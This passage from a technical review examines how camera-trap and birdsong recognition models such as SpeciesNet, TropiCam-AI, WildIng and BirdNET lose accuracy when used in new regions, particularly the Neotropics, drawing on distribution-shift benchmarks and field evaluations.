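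The empty-picture model lost only 3 to 7 points in Tanzania, New Zealand and South Africa. This agrees with what Beery and colleagues found for detectors, and it fits MegaDetector's main use as a filter for blank pictures.

Tabak and colleagues draw a more practical conclusion than O'Shea-Wheller and Murray. They advise some users to train a new model on pictures from their own sites, and their software lets users do this. They note that having the correct species among the model's top five guesses only 65% of the time may be enough for someone who is searching for a rare or invasive species and plans to look at the candidates anyway. When they trained on progressively more datasets, from one up to 18, accuracy on outside pictures rose. A benchmark score from one place may be a poor guide to accuracy in another, but the loss depends partly on how varied the training data are, which developers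 can change.

### iWildCam, the standard test

Machine-learning researchers now measure this kind of loss with a shared test. *WILDS* (2020) is a collection of ten datasets for studying distribution shift, including iWildCam, a set of camera-trap pictures with 182 species labels. The iWildCam training set covers more than 200 cameras. The main test uses only pictures from other cameras, and a second test uses new pictures from the training cameras, so researchers can compare accuracy at new and familiar cameras.

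The usual score is macro F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each species, so a species with 20 pictures counts as much as one with 20,000. The test uses it because rare and endangered species are the most important to monitor accurately. Macro F1 scores are much lower than plain accuracy scores, because a model can score well on accuracy by recognising a few common animals.

*Finetune like you pretrain* (2022) lists the leading results at the time:

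| Model | Familiar cameras | New cameras | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 47.5 | 33.0 | 14.5 |
| PNASNet | 52.8 | 38.5 | 14.3 |
| ViT-L | 55.8 | 41.4 | 14.4 |
| ViT-L, more than 70 models combined | 57.6 | 43.3 | 14.3 |
| ViT-L with larger pictures and a new training method | 59.9 | 46.0 | 13.9 |

Scores rose by about 13 points at both familiar and new cameras, so the gap between the scores hardly changed. *AutoFT* (2024) later raised the score at new cameras by another 6 points, to about 52.

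Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, report more recent results with a smaller network. They start from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on captioned images, and train it further on iWildCam. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 47.2 at familiar cameras and 35.6 at new ones. Their method, which limits how much the training can change what CLIP has already learned, scored 49.6 and 38.1. Before any training on iWildCam, CLIP did no better at the familiar cameras (8.7) than at the new ones (11.0), but it was nearly useless at both.

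iWildCam holds out cameras, whereas a tool that moves into the Neotropics also meets a new list of species. An earlier contest came closer to that situation. *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) presents itself as the first dataset designed to test models on a new region where only some of the species match the training set. Its authors took the difficulty of the contest as proof that the best methods of the time could not handle this kind of change.

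### Smaller losses in southern Africa and Britain

Some recent regional tools lose much less accuracy in new places. The species classifier in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, built for southern Africa, had a macro F1 of 0.991 on its own held-out pictures and 0.902 on datasets outside its training collection. Its accuracy was between 0.894 and 0.913 in desert, savanna and woodland, so it doesn't seem to depend on any one kind of background. The detector missed the animal in only 1.6% of the outside pictures.

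Even this 9-point drop may overstate the effect of place. The 0.991 is for the classifier alone on ready-made crops, while the outside test also includes the detector's mistakes. With the detector included, F1 on the home pictures was 0.916. That figure is probably too low, because many of the detector's apparent false alarms were real animals that nobody had marked. These results are for a model used inside the region it was built for, so they are evidence about new sites but only weak evidence about new continents.

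Accuracy can also fall sharply in places with plenty of data. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) tested three classifiers on 20,212 British pictures from outside their developers' training sets. SpeciesNet gave the exact right answer for 59.0% of them. DeepFaune, a free classifier for European wildlife, did so for 56.5%, and a version of DeepFaune trained further on British animals did so for 88.8%. Britain isn't tropical and has many wildlife records, so a general tool's poor result in the Neotropics doesn't by itself indicate a problem specific to the tropics.

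The British figures also depend on the scoring. Compared like for like instead of by exact species name, the original DeepFaune had a macro F1 of 0.855 and the British version 0.850. The 32-point difference between them therefore seems to come more from how finely they name animals than from how well they recognise them. The drop that an ecologist sees will depend on whether the study needs "red squirrel" or only "squirrel".

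### Accuracy on the line

The best evidence against O'Shea-Wheller and Murray comes from *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021). O'Shea-Wheller and Murray write that benchmark scores may have no relation to true error rates, or even an inverse one. They cite a study of bird flocks in which the models with the best standard scores were not the most accurate when researchers checked the results by hand. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds and plotted each model's score on familiar data against its score on shifted data.

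For most of the datasets, the two scores fell close to a line when plotted against each other. R², which measures how closely points follow a line (1 is a perfect fit), was 0.98 or higher for satellite images and for several sets of everyday photographs. The fit was weaker on iWildCam, the wildlife dataset. There, R² was 0.88 for 66 models first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs, and 0.54 for 63 models trained only on camera-trap pictures.

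The line becomes straight only after a change of scale:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy in the new place) = slope × Φ⁻¹(accuracy in the familiar place) + offset

The probit function, Φ⁻¹, converts an accuracy into a position on the bell curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2.

Miller and colleagues show with a simplified case how such a line can arise. Suppose a model takes measurements from pictures of two species, and the measurements for each species scatter in a bell curve around a centre. A simple classifier draws a straight boundary between the two centres. Its accuracy depends on the distance from a centre to the boundary, divided by the scatter. If the new place shrinks the distance between the species by a factor α and multiplies the scatter by γ, this ratio is multiplied by α/γ for every such classifier, good or bad, so the slope of the line is α/γ. The new place may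 also shift the centres in a random direction, but this has very little effect when the model takes many measurements.

The following figures use this formula with an offset of zero and two invented places, one where the slope is 0.7 and one where it is 0.3:

| Model | Familiar place | New place, slope 0.7 | New place, slope 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 76% | 62% |
| B | 93% | 85% | 67% |
| C | 98% | 92% | 73% |

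Model C is the most accurate everywhere, so an ecologist who picked it for its score in the familiar place would have the best model in both new places. But C loses 6 points in one new place and 25 in the other, and the ecologist can't tell from its 98% score in the familiar place which loss to expect. The loss depends on the slope, and measuring the slope normally takes labelled pictures from the new place.

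Tabak and colleagues' results show the same thing with real data. One model that scored 96.8% at home scored 91.3%, 56.2%, 50.7% and 36.3% in four other places, so each place must have had its own line. The iWildCam table also fits the pattern, since its five models rank in the same order at familiar and new cameras and all lose about 14 points.

Miller and colleagues' finding therefore supports using benchmark scores to rank models, which O'Shea-Wheller and Murray largely accept when they call the scores useful for comparing designs. It doesn't support using a score to predict accuracy in the field, which is the use they mainly criticize. Their stronger claim, that scores may be unrelated or inversely related to errors, looks exaggerated as a general description of image models, although such cases exist.

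The ranking is also of limited use to ecologists, because the line connects models that learned from the same training data. On iWildCam, models first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from those that were not. An ecologist in Peru is usually choosing between finished tools, such as SpeciesNet and a regional classifier, whose developers trained them on different collections and tested them on different pictures. Miller and colleagues' result gives no reason to expect the tool with the higher published score to do better in Peru. It is more useful to someone who has trained several versions of a model on one collection and wants to know which to use in the field.

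Small differences in score between models aren't reliable either. In Morelli and colleagues' comparison, one method scored 45.8 at familiar cameras and 37.0 at new ones, while ordinary fine-tuning scored 47.2 and 35.6. The ranking reversed at the new cameras, though differences this small could be due to chance.

### Estimating the drop without labels

Some researchers have tried to estimate the drop in accuracy from unlabelled pictures. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) counts how often pairs of models give the same answer, which requires no labels. When models' accuracy on new pictures has a linear relationship to their accuracy on familiar ones, their agreement tends to follow nearly the same line. A researcher can therefore find the slope and offset from agreement, then apply them to the models' known accuracy on familiar pictures to estimate their accuracy on new ones.

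The method works only where the line exists. *ALSA* (2025) instead estimates accuracy from a model's raw output scores. Its average error stayed below 10 percentage points on every dataset tested, while each of the older methods exceeded that on at least one. *ALSA* acknowledges that no method can guarantee a correct estimate under all conditions. An ecologist could use an estimate that may be off by several points to rule out a model that is right half the time, but not to confirm the 90% precision that Sethi and colleagues require.

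### When the line breaks

Miller and colleagues found exceptions to their own result. On tissue images, models that were equally accurate at the hospitals they were trained on ranged from near chance to excellent at a new hospital. The relationship between accuracy in familiar and new places was also weaker for another version of iWildCam that divided the pictures differently.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with nuisance features, details that have nothing to do with the right answer, can be enough to reverse the relation, so that models that do better on familiar data do worse on shifted data. For a simple linear classifier, the paper proves when this noise leads to large errors after a shift. Camera-trap collections plausibly have both, since many blank frames are labeled with the species that appeared elsewhere in the burst,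 and every picture includes a background.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular benchmarks contain no shift that makes spurious correlations fail. A spurious correlation is a pattern that helps a model in its training setting for the wrong reason. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model that learns to call any animal on green grass a cow, because most of its cow pictures include pasture. This shortcut should lower accuracy in a place where the cows stand on sand. Without such a shift, models that use shortcuts still score well, and accuracy in the new setting rises with accuracy in the training setting. If they are right, finding this relationship on a benchmark is weak evidence that the ranking of models will hold in a place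 where the shortcuts fail.

A second group that includes Salaudeen and Beery found the problem inside the existing tests. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that searches shifted test data for subsets on which the models that did best on data like their training data do worst. The program found such subsets in widely used benchmarks, and some of them made up more than half of the shifted data.

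An average can easily hide this. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 pictures from a new forest show large animals in daylight and 300 show small deer at night. Model A, the better one at home, gets 90% of the daylight pictures and 30% of the deer pictures right, while Model B gets 70% and 50%. Overall, A is right 72% of the time and B 64%, so the ranking from home appears to hold, but B is much better for someone studying the deer.

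A program that searches for examples with a reversed relation will probably find some by chance in any large dataset. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues answer that the pictures in each of their subsets have something in common. The size of the subsets also makes chance a less likely explanation. They softened their claim slightly between versions of the paper, from an abstract that called the line "often" a product of averaging to a published one that says it "can be". Their program needs the correct answers, so an ecologist would have to label pictures from a new forest before using it to find a model's weak spots there.

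## The case that more tropical data will close the gap

Tabak and colleagues' models became more accurate on pictures from outside their training data as they trained on more datasets. Many developers conclude that the Neotropics mainly need more training data. Ruiz and colleagues make this argument for birds, noting that most sound datasets come from temperate regions and that models trained on them often do worse in tropical landscapes.

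Some teams try to close the gap by building a model for one region from pictures or recordings collected there. Others build foundation models, which are large models trained on very broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. They hope that enough data about the whole living world will cover the tropics too. Both approaches have produced high scores, but few of those scores come from tests in parts of the Neotropics that supplied no training data.

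### TropiCam-AI and the forest canopy

Most camera traps stand near the ground, so models trained on their pictures have few examples of monkeys, sloths or toucans. Zampetti, Santini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Introducing TropiCam-AI* that SpeciesNet had more than 1,000 training images for only three primate species of the Neotropical canopy. Their model identifies 84 kinds of tree-dwelling mammals and birds, 63 of them to species level, and covers all 24 genera of New World monkeys.

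| Source | Images |
|---|---|
| Camera traps, Brazil | 77,657 |
| Camera traps, Peru | 48,670 |
| Camera traps, Costa Rica | 44,857 |
| Camera traps, French Guiana | 18,221 |
| iNaturalist | 53,960 |

Mongabay, an environmental news site, reports that Zampetti spent three months in Brazil collecting material with local communities. Researchers elsewhere supplied the rest. The camera-trap images come from nine sites. Many are frames extracted from about 26,000 videos at three per second, so the images are less varied than the totals suggest.

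TropiCam-AI labeled 90.7% of its test images correctly when it had to choose one label from its full list, and 95.0% when it could give a less specific answer. If no species scores at least 0.75, the software adds up the scores of all the species in each genus and checks again, then does the same for families, orders and classes. In one picture of a partly hidden black spider monkey, the correct species scored 0.643. The genus total was also too low, but the spider monkey family reached 0.831, so the software reported the family.

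The extra 4.3 points come from correct but vaguer answers. The collared titi, a small monkey, is an extreme case. The model never identified it without the fallback, and with the fallback it got 58.6% of the images right, mostly by answering "primate".

The test images were a random tenth of the collection. Zampetti and colleagues put pictures taken within 15 minutes of each other in the same set, so near-copies could not end up in both the training and the test set. However, images from the same camera could still appear in both, and Beery and colleagues found much higher error rates at new cameras than at cameras used in training.

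A second test used 1,880 images from a separate survey in the Médio Juruá region of the western Brazilian Amazon. The model identified 83.7% of the animal sequences correctly and made no mistakes on 16 of the 32 species. Raising the fallback threshold to 0.95 increased accuracy to 93.3%, but the model then identified fewer animals to species level. The survey was new, but one of the training datasets came from the same region, and the paper reports no results for a forest far from the nine training sites.

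The team also trained the model with and without iNaturalist photographs and compared the results on camera-trap images of 50 taxa. Adding the photographs raised F1 for 21 taxa, by 5.4 points on average. F1 did not change for 16 taxa, and it fell for 13, by 6.2 points on average and by 22 in the worst case. Overall accuracy rose by only 0.42 points. People take iNaturalist photographs in good light with the animal in the middle of the frame, which may explain why adding them sometimes lowered F1. The final model uses them only for the taxa they helped.

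### A model for 667 birds

In *The evolutionary structure of acoustic learnability*, Cortés-Parra, Hortúa and Ríos-Orjuela (2026) trained networks to identify 667 bird species of northern South America. They used only Xeno-canto recordings with the site's top quality rating, which they cut into five-second clips and turned into 215,188 spectrograms. The best network identified 94.48% of the test clips correctly, with a macro F1 of 94.30%. F1 was at least 0.80 for 663 of the 667 species.

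The team never put clips from one recording in both the training and the test set. But the test recordings, like the training recordings, are mostly focal recordings with a top rating. They add that the same person may have recorded the same individual bird several times, and those recordings could be in both sets.

The network must also choose one of its 667 species for every clip, which suits a recording of one bird but not a soundscape. About four in five of the five-second windows in Ruiz and colleagues' Colombian recordings contain no marked bird. Using the network on such recordings would require a score threshold or a separate bird detector, and the 94.48% doesn't measure how well that would work. For comparison, Cortés-Parra and colleagues cite a macro F1 of 0.868 from Ardila-Villamizar and colleagues (2026) on an independent Neotropical dataset.

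They also ran BirdNET on 11,695 of their test recordings, counting only the 664 species that both models cover:

| Model | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Regional model | 95.7% | 0.952 |
| BirdNET 2.4 | 90.3% | 0.900 |

The regional model made fewer than half as many errors as BirdNET. It had the advantage of training on recordings from the same source as the test recordings, with the same quality filter. BirdNET may also have had an advantage, since some of the test recordings may have been in its training data. The authors therefore present the result as a technical benchmark and don't claim that their model is better in general.

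BirdNET identified nine in ten of these recordings of South American birds, so it has learned something useful about the songs of most of the species. Unless that score comes largely from recordings it trained on, any serious trouble it has in Neotropical forests would come more from distance, noise and overlapping calls than from unfamiliar species, and additional clean recordings would do little to fix those problems.

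The number of recordings per species had only a modest effect on the regional model's accuracy. Species with larger ranges were slightly harder to identify, perhaps because widespread birds have more dialects or because more people record them with more varied equipment. But the best of the statistical models tested, which used geography, explained only about 2% of the differences in accuracy between species.

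### PteroSet

Field recordings with every call marked would address the problem more directly. Ruiz and colleagues published PteroSet, a collection of Colombian recordings, as both training data and a test. Its 563 files come from Puerto Asís in Putumayo, where the Andes meet the Amazon, and Pivijay in Magdalena, an area of farms and pasture in the Caribbean lowlands.

The recordings come from five projects, four in Putumayo and one in Magdalena. Ruiz and colleagues trained a simple network to decide whether a five-second window contains any bird. They trained it on four projects and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this until each project had served as the test.

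| Project held out | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magdalena | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Putumayo 1 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Putumayo 2 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Putumayo 3 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Putumayo 4 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

When the team held out a Putumayo project, the network still trained on three others from the same region, but when they held out Magdalena, it trained only on Putumayo. The published figures imply that it raised false alarms in about 39% of the windows without birds in the Magdalena test, compared with 4% to 9% in the Putumayo tests. Birds were more common in the Magdalena windows, which should have raised precision, so the drop in precision probably comes from unfamiliar sounds.

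The size of the drop is uncertain because there is only one Magdalena project. But the network only had to detect birds, and it still did worse in another part of the same country. Training data from elsewhere in the Neotropics may help much less than data from the region where a tool will be used.

PteroSet also has few labels for most species. Four bird species, led by the violaceous jay with 914 labels, account for a third of the 6,702 species labels. The other 164 species average 27 labels each. In three of the Putumayo projects, the annotators concentrated on a few species of interest, so the label counts don't show how common each bird is.

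### SpeciesNet against a small regional model

The best direct comparison of a regional and a worldwide model comes from Africa. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* compares SpeciesNet 4.0.3a, the worldwide model, with the regional classifier for sub-Saharan animals on about 31,000 pictures from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi. None of the regional model's training pictures came from those countries. The comparison also includes YOLOv10x, which finds and names animals in a single step and was trained on the same regional collection.

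| Model | Training pictures | Species accuracy | Pictures in which it found an animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional classifier with MegaDetector | 52,292 | 90.1% | 98.4% |
| YOLOv10x | Same regional collection | 55.6% | 76.6% |
| SpeciesNet | More than 65 million | 53.0% | 97.7% |

SpeciesNet scored low mostly because it often did not name a species. It named one in only 57% of the pictures, and 93.6% of those names were right. For another 31.7% it gave a correct but broad label, such as "bovidae family" for a buffalo. These labels count as errors in the test because the system is meant to alert rangers to particular species, and a family name would not trigger an alert. If broad labels counted as correct, SpeciesNet would have been right about 85% of the time. It gave a wrong species name in fewer than 4% of the pictures, compared with about 8% for the regional model. SpeciesNet might therefore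 suit someone who wants a reliable first sort, but it would be a poor choice for counting roan antelope, which it named in at most 22% of pictures. In the Malawian woodland it named the right species only 34% of the time.

YOLOv10x was trained on the same regional data as the best model but did hardly better than SpeciesNet, because it failed to find any animal in about a quarter of the pictures. So regional data alone did not produce the 90%. The successful system combines regional data with much broader training. It uses MegaDetector, which has that broader training, to find the animal. Its classifier starts from DINOv3, a general image model from Meta, and learns the local species from the 52,292 regional pictures. That dataset is small enough for a group of field projects to assemble.

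A Neotropical version would have a harder task. The African model covers only 33 kinds of animals, many of them large and distinctive, while TropiCam-AI has to tell apart several similar monkeys in one genus.

### BioCLIP and WildIng

BioCLIP applies CLIP's approach to living things. It was trained to match pictures with taxonomic names, using 10 million images of more than 454,000 taxa. Because the names include genus and family, it can sometimes use a species' relatives to identify it even if the species is missing from the training data. Its successor, *BioCLIP 2* (2025), uses the TreeOfLife-200M collection and improves on the first version's classification by 18.1%, according to *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images*.

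*How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) tests BioCLIP 2 with about a million possible answers. The model chose the right phylum 92.5% of the time and the right species 54.5% of the time. In one error, it labelled a white pine as the white pine barkminer, a moth named after the tree. The species result is impressive, but it doesn't show how the model handles camera-trap pictures from a new region.

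In *WildIng*, Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026) trained a model of the same name on 230,971 camera-trap pictures from the Serengeti in Tanzania. They then tested it on Beery and colleagues' pictures from the American Southwest, where the landscape and many of the animals are different.

WildIng is based on the idea that a description of an animal changes less between continents than the background of a photograph. ChatGPT writes several short descriptions of each species. For each new picture, a second model, LLaVA, describes the animal in words. The software then makes two comparisons, one between the picture and the species descriptions and one between LLaVA's words and the species descriptions. It combines them with a weight α:

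match = α × (picture match) + (1 − α) × (description match)

The test across continents used α = 0.5 and took the species with the highest match as the identification. A user can add a species by adding its description, without retraining the model.

The American pictures come in two groups, each from a different set of cameras. WildIng is built on Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP that accepts longer descriptions. A CLIP adapter is a small trainable layer added to CLIP.

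| Model | Camera-trap training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioCLIP | None | 21.1% | 14.5% |
| CLIP | None | 39.1% | 34.7% |
| Long-CLIP | None | 42.4% | 37.6% |
| CLIP adapter | Serengeti | 27.5% | 16.2% |
| WildIng | Serengeti | 50.1% | 40.0% |
| WildIng | American Southwest | 84.1% | 75.8% |

Training on African pictures made CLIP worse at identifying species in American ones. The adapter had reached 84.8% on other Serengeti pictures, so testing there did not reveal the problem. WildIng did not have this problem and improved on Long-CLIP by 8 points in the first group and 2 in the second, though the second gain is about as large as the variation between training runs. WildIng's accuracy also depends on which language model writes the descriptions, and it fell below 30% in the first group when other models replaced ChatGPT.

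Training on pictures from the right region made a much bigger difference. It raised WildIng's accuracy by 34 points in the first group and 36 in the second, although that experiment also trained more of the network. This result supports collecting regional data more strongly than using text descriptions.

The first BioCLIP did worse than plain CLIP here, even though the American Southwest has many naturalists and the test has only 16 classes. A shortage of data about these animals therefore probably doesn't explain the result. BioCLIP may have done worse because the animals in camera-trap pictures are dark, blurred and partly hidden, unlike those in the photographs it learned from. If so, the same problem could affect Neotropical species, even if people add many more ordinary photographs of them.

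### Perch

Google's Perch is the closest equivalent for sound. *Perch 2.0* (2025) reports the best results at the time on two sets of animal-sound tests, BirdSet and BEANS, with a fairly small network trained mainly to name species. The developers chose a small network so that people with little computing power could adapt it. To adapt it, a user leaves the network unchanged, uses it to convert each window of sound into a list of numbers, and trains one simple layer on these numbers with a few local labels.

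The numbers that Perch 2.0 produces from a recording can be useful for sounds that its training data barely include. In *Perch 2.0 transfers 'whale' to underwater tasks*, Burns, Harrell and colleagues (2025) applied the model to marine mammals, which are almost absent from its 14,597 training species. With a few labelled examples, it did better than the alternatives, including earlier models built for whales, on most tasks.

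A specialist model can still outperform a more general one. *Decoding Insect Song* (2026) compares Perch 2.0 with PULSE, a model for crickets, grasshoppers and their relatives, on field recordings from a new environment. PULSE was better both with and without local labels. The newest member of the Perch family, Chasmai and colleagues' MetaPerch, learns from the information attached to recordings as well as the species names. These models are promising for Neotropical forests because they may reduce the number of local labels a project needs, though they don't remove the need for labels.

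### What twenty pictures are worth

The case for more data depends on how quickly accuracy improves as data accumulate. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured this for CLIP and similar models. For each of 4,029 concepts, including animals, foods and aircraft, they counted the training pictures that showed it and had captions mentioning it, then compared that count with the models' accuracy on the concept.

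Accuracy rose by about the same number of points with each tenfold increase in pictures. The pattern remained after the 50 million training pictures most similar to the test pictures were removed, and also when a model was trained only on artificial images.

Their published averages allow a rough estimate for a species with 20 pictures. Fitting a line to the averages for concepts with between 1 and 10,000 pictures gives the following, where n is the number of training pictures of the concept:

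accuracy, trained on 12 million captioned pictures = 18.5 + 10.8 × log₁₀(n)

accuracy, trained on 400 million captioned pictures = 48.3 + 6.0 × log₁₀(n)

Both models use the same network design. For a concept with 20 pictures, the first model's expected accuracy is 18.5 + 10.8 × log₁₀(20), or about 33%.

| Pictures of the species | Trained on 12 million | Trained on 400 million |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 56% |
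| 200 | 43% | 62% |
| 2,000 | 54% | 68% |

Doubling the pictures from 20 to 40 would add about 3 points for the smaller model and 2 for the larger one. The smaller model would need about 830 pictures to reach 50%. A survey that photographs a rare cat 20 times a year would need 10 years to collect 200 pictures and 100 years to collect 2,000. Closing the gap species by species would therefore be very slow for the rarest animals unless many projects pool their pictures.

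However, the same rule means that extra pictures help most for species that have few. Twenty more pictures of a species with 20 should help as much as 2,000 more of a species with 2,000. A project with a fixed labelling budget would gain more from labelling pictures of its rare species than from labelling another thousand pictures of agoutis.

The right-hand column also supports the case for foundation models. For a species with 20 pictures, moving to the larger collection adds about 24 points, slightly more than the smaller model gains from a hundred times as many pictures of that species. The comparison is rough because the concepts with 20 pictures differ between the two collections. But it suggests that a model can get better at identifying a rare animal by training on pictures of other things.

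Udandarao and colleagues tested image-recognition models on 290 of the rarest concepts in web pictures, including the Tropical Kingbird, a common bird in Costa Rica and Brazil. One of OpenAI's CLIP models scored 75.5% on ImageNet but 45.3% on the rare concepts. A larger model trained on more carefully filtered data scored 83.4% and 71.9%, which cut the gap from 30 points to about 12.

These figures aren't a reliable guide to how a wildlife classifier will perform, because CLIP learns from captions and often has to choose among hundreds of names, while TropiCam-AI learns from checked labels and chooses among 84. TropiCam-AI correctly identified more than 95% of the test images for 36 taxa, including pygmy marmosets and emperor tamarins, which had fewer than 200 images each. A classifier with a short list of names can evidently learn a distinctive animal from few images, at least for use at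 the sites that supplied them.

Moving a model to a new place seems to hurt its recognition of rare species more than common ones. *Benchmarking NACTI Species Recognition in Long-Tailed Regimes* (2026) uses 3.7 million North American camera-trap pictures, more than half from a single class. A model trained with methods designed to help rare classes reached 99.40% on held-out pictures and did better on outside datasets than one with ordinary training. However, the specially trained model's predictions for the rarest classes still broke down when the outside pictures were very different from the training pictures.

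*Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) reports that how well CLIP handles pictures of objects that never appear together in its training data depends on how often each object appears there separately. This is encouraging for regional work because it suggests that a model could combine what it learned about an animal in one collection with what it learned about a habitat in another.

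*Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) is less encouraging. It uses artificial pictures of paired objects and measures how much more often the two occur together in the training data than chance would predict. CLIP's accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with this measure and a gap of 18 points, and larger models improved little. Neither paper tested wild animals. But if the result applies to them, a thousand daylight photographs of ocelots would help less with identifying ocelots in night-time camera images than their number suggests. That would be consistent with TropiCam-AI identifying 13 taxa less well after its developers added iNaturalist photographs.

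## What the tools find and what they miss in the Neotropics

Much of the disagreement so far is between researchers who measured different things. When Sethi and colleagues checked BirdNET's detections in Brazil and Costa Rica, nearly all the species they tested passed, but they did not try to count the calls BirdNET missed. To do that, someone has to mark every bird call in a recording and compare the marks with the software's output. Funosas and colleagues did this for recordings from every inhabited continent, so they could measure precision and recall on the same material.

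### BirdNET against expert listeners

The researchers took 4,224 one-minute recordings from 67 sites. At each site, an ornithologist who knew the local birds marked the start and end of every song and call (both are "calls" below) and named the species. The researchers then ran BirdNET 2.4 with its default threshold of 0.1. They overlapped its three-second windows by two seconds, so that a call cut off at the edge of one window would usually fall whole inside another.

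A detection counted as correct if the expert had marked the same species at the same moment. Calls by unlisted species counted as missed, because Funosas and colleagues wanted to measure the share of birds an ecologist would detect in practice. The precision and recall figures below are averages over sites, with 95% intervals in brackets. A species counts as found if BirdNET identified it correctly at least once in the region.

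| Region | Calls marked | Precision | Recall | Species marked | Species found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central and South America | 27,582 | 0.71 (0.65–0.76) | 0.46 (0.38–0.54) | 482 | 56% |
| Europe | 29,781 | 0.61 (0.54–0.67) | 0.51 (0.44–0.57) | 182 | 82% |
| North America | 8,748 | 0.65 (0.54–0.75) | 0.52 (0.35–0.66) | 164 | 76% |
| Oceania | 8,085 | 0.69 (0.57–0.78) | 0.45 (0.17–0.73) | 54 | 59% |
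| Asia | 8,410 | 0.68 (0.44–0.88) | 0.26 (0.18–0.34) | 106 | 58% |
| Africa | 6,455 | 0.57 (0.45–0.72) | 0.24 (0.16–0.30) | 169 | 49% |

BirdNET's average precision was higher in Central and South America than in any other region, and its recall there was only 5 or 6 points lower than in Europe and North America. In Africa and Asia, it missed about three calls in four. On these two measures, its results in the Neotropics look more like those in Europe than those in Africa or Asia.

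Suppose that birds make 100 calls in a set of recordings and that each correct detection matches one call. The averages then give:

| Region | Calls found | Calls missed | False detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central and South America | 46 | 54 | 19 |
| Europe | 51 | 49 | 33 |
| North America | 52 | 48 | 28 |
| Asia | 26 | 74 | 12 |
| Africa | 24 | 76 | 18 |

BirdNET detects five more of the calls in Europe than in Central and South America, but also makes 14 more false detections. F1 calculated from the same averages is 0.55 for Europe and 0.56 for Central and South America. The real counts would differ because BirdNET can detect one call in several overlapping windows.

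The small number of false detections explains the high Neotropical precision. Funosas and colleagues calculated how often BirdNET reported a species that was absent from a window. The rate per species was about 3 in 100,000 in Central and South America and 6 in 100,000 in Europe, and the intervals don't overlap. They infer that false detections are the main limit on precision in Europe, while the main problem in Central and South America is too few correct detections.

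Those results are for one threshold. Across all thresholds, the adjusted area under the precision-recall curve was 0.23 in North America, 0.16 in Europe, 0.13 in Central and South America, 0.04 in Africa and 0.03 in Asia. These figures fit both descriptions that members of the team have given of the Neotropical result: the paper calls it moderate, while Pérez-Granados, in *Optimizing BirdNET*, groups Central and South America with Europe and North America as places where BirdNET did better.

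### The missing species

The gap is much wider for species than for calls. BirdNET found 269 of the 482 species that experts marked in Central and South America, and 149 of 182 in Europe. Of the 213 Neotropical species it missed, 7 were not on its species list and the range filter had removed 28. The other 178 were on BirdNET's list for the site, but it never identified them correctly.

Part of this gap arises because the two regions have similar numbers of marked calls but the Neotropical ones cover far more species, leaving 57 calls per species against 164 in Europe. A European species missed at one site also has more chances to be detected at another. The gap is smaller within a single site. BirdNET found 59% of the species at the average Central or South American site, against 69% in Europe and 70% in North America.

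Chance can't explain all of these misses, though. If BirdNET detected each call with a probability of 0.46, independently of the others, it would miss a species entirely 54% of the time if the species called once, 5% of the time if it called five times, and 0.2% of the time if it called ten times. Some of the 178 species probably called only once or twice in the recordings, but any that called ten times or more were almost certainly species that BirdNET recognises badly. The average recall of 0.46 therefore combines species whose calls BirdNET mostly finds with species it misses entirely.

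At the average Central or South American site, only 34% of the species BirdNET reported were correct. If an expert marked 50 species at such a site, BirdNET would find about 30 of them and report more than 50 others in error. The share of correct species was 28% in Europe and 37% in North America. Because of these errors, an ecologist who wants a species list needs a higher threshold than one who wants to find calls. *Optimization of passive acoustic bird surveys* (2025), which used the same recordings, recommends 0.1 to 0.3 for finding calls and about 0.5 for species lists, if missed and false detections matter equally. Funosas and colleagues found that the best threshold for a species list rises to about 0.9 when precision matters much more than recall.

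For individual calls, F1 was highest at a threshold of 0.1 and fell steadily above it. Since 0.1 was the lowest threshold the team tried, the best threshold may be lower.

### How far to trust the regional comparison

Funosas and colleagues describe their regional results as "moderate heterogeneity rather than clear-cut regional contrasts", because many of the intervals overlap. The recall intervals for Central and South America, Europe and North America overlap almost entirely. The data are consistent with a Neotropical recall slightly above Europe's or 10 points below it. The low recall in Africa and Asia is more certain, since the intervals there have upper limits of 0.30 and 0.34.

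The Neotropical average also depends on where the recorders were placed. Most of the data for Central and South America come from a few countries, mainly Brazil and Colombia. According to Ruiz and colleagues, the Colombian recordings come from coffee-growing areas in the Andes and the grasslands of the Orinoco, so they leave out the country's Amazonian forests. The study has no recordings from cities or croplands in any region.

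The study counts Mexico as part of North America because the team divided the Americas partly by where public training data are plentiful. But southern Mexico belongs to the Neotropics as biologists usually define them. If BirdNET does worse there than in the United States and Canada, including Mexico lowers the North American figures, and the real contrast between the temperate north and the tropics is larger than the table suggests. The regional averages don't show whether it does.

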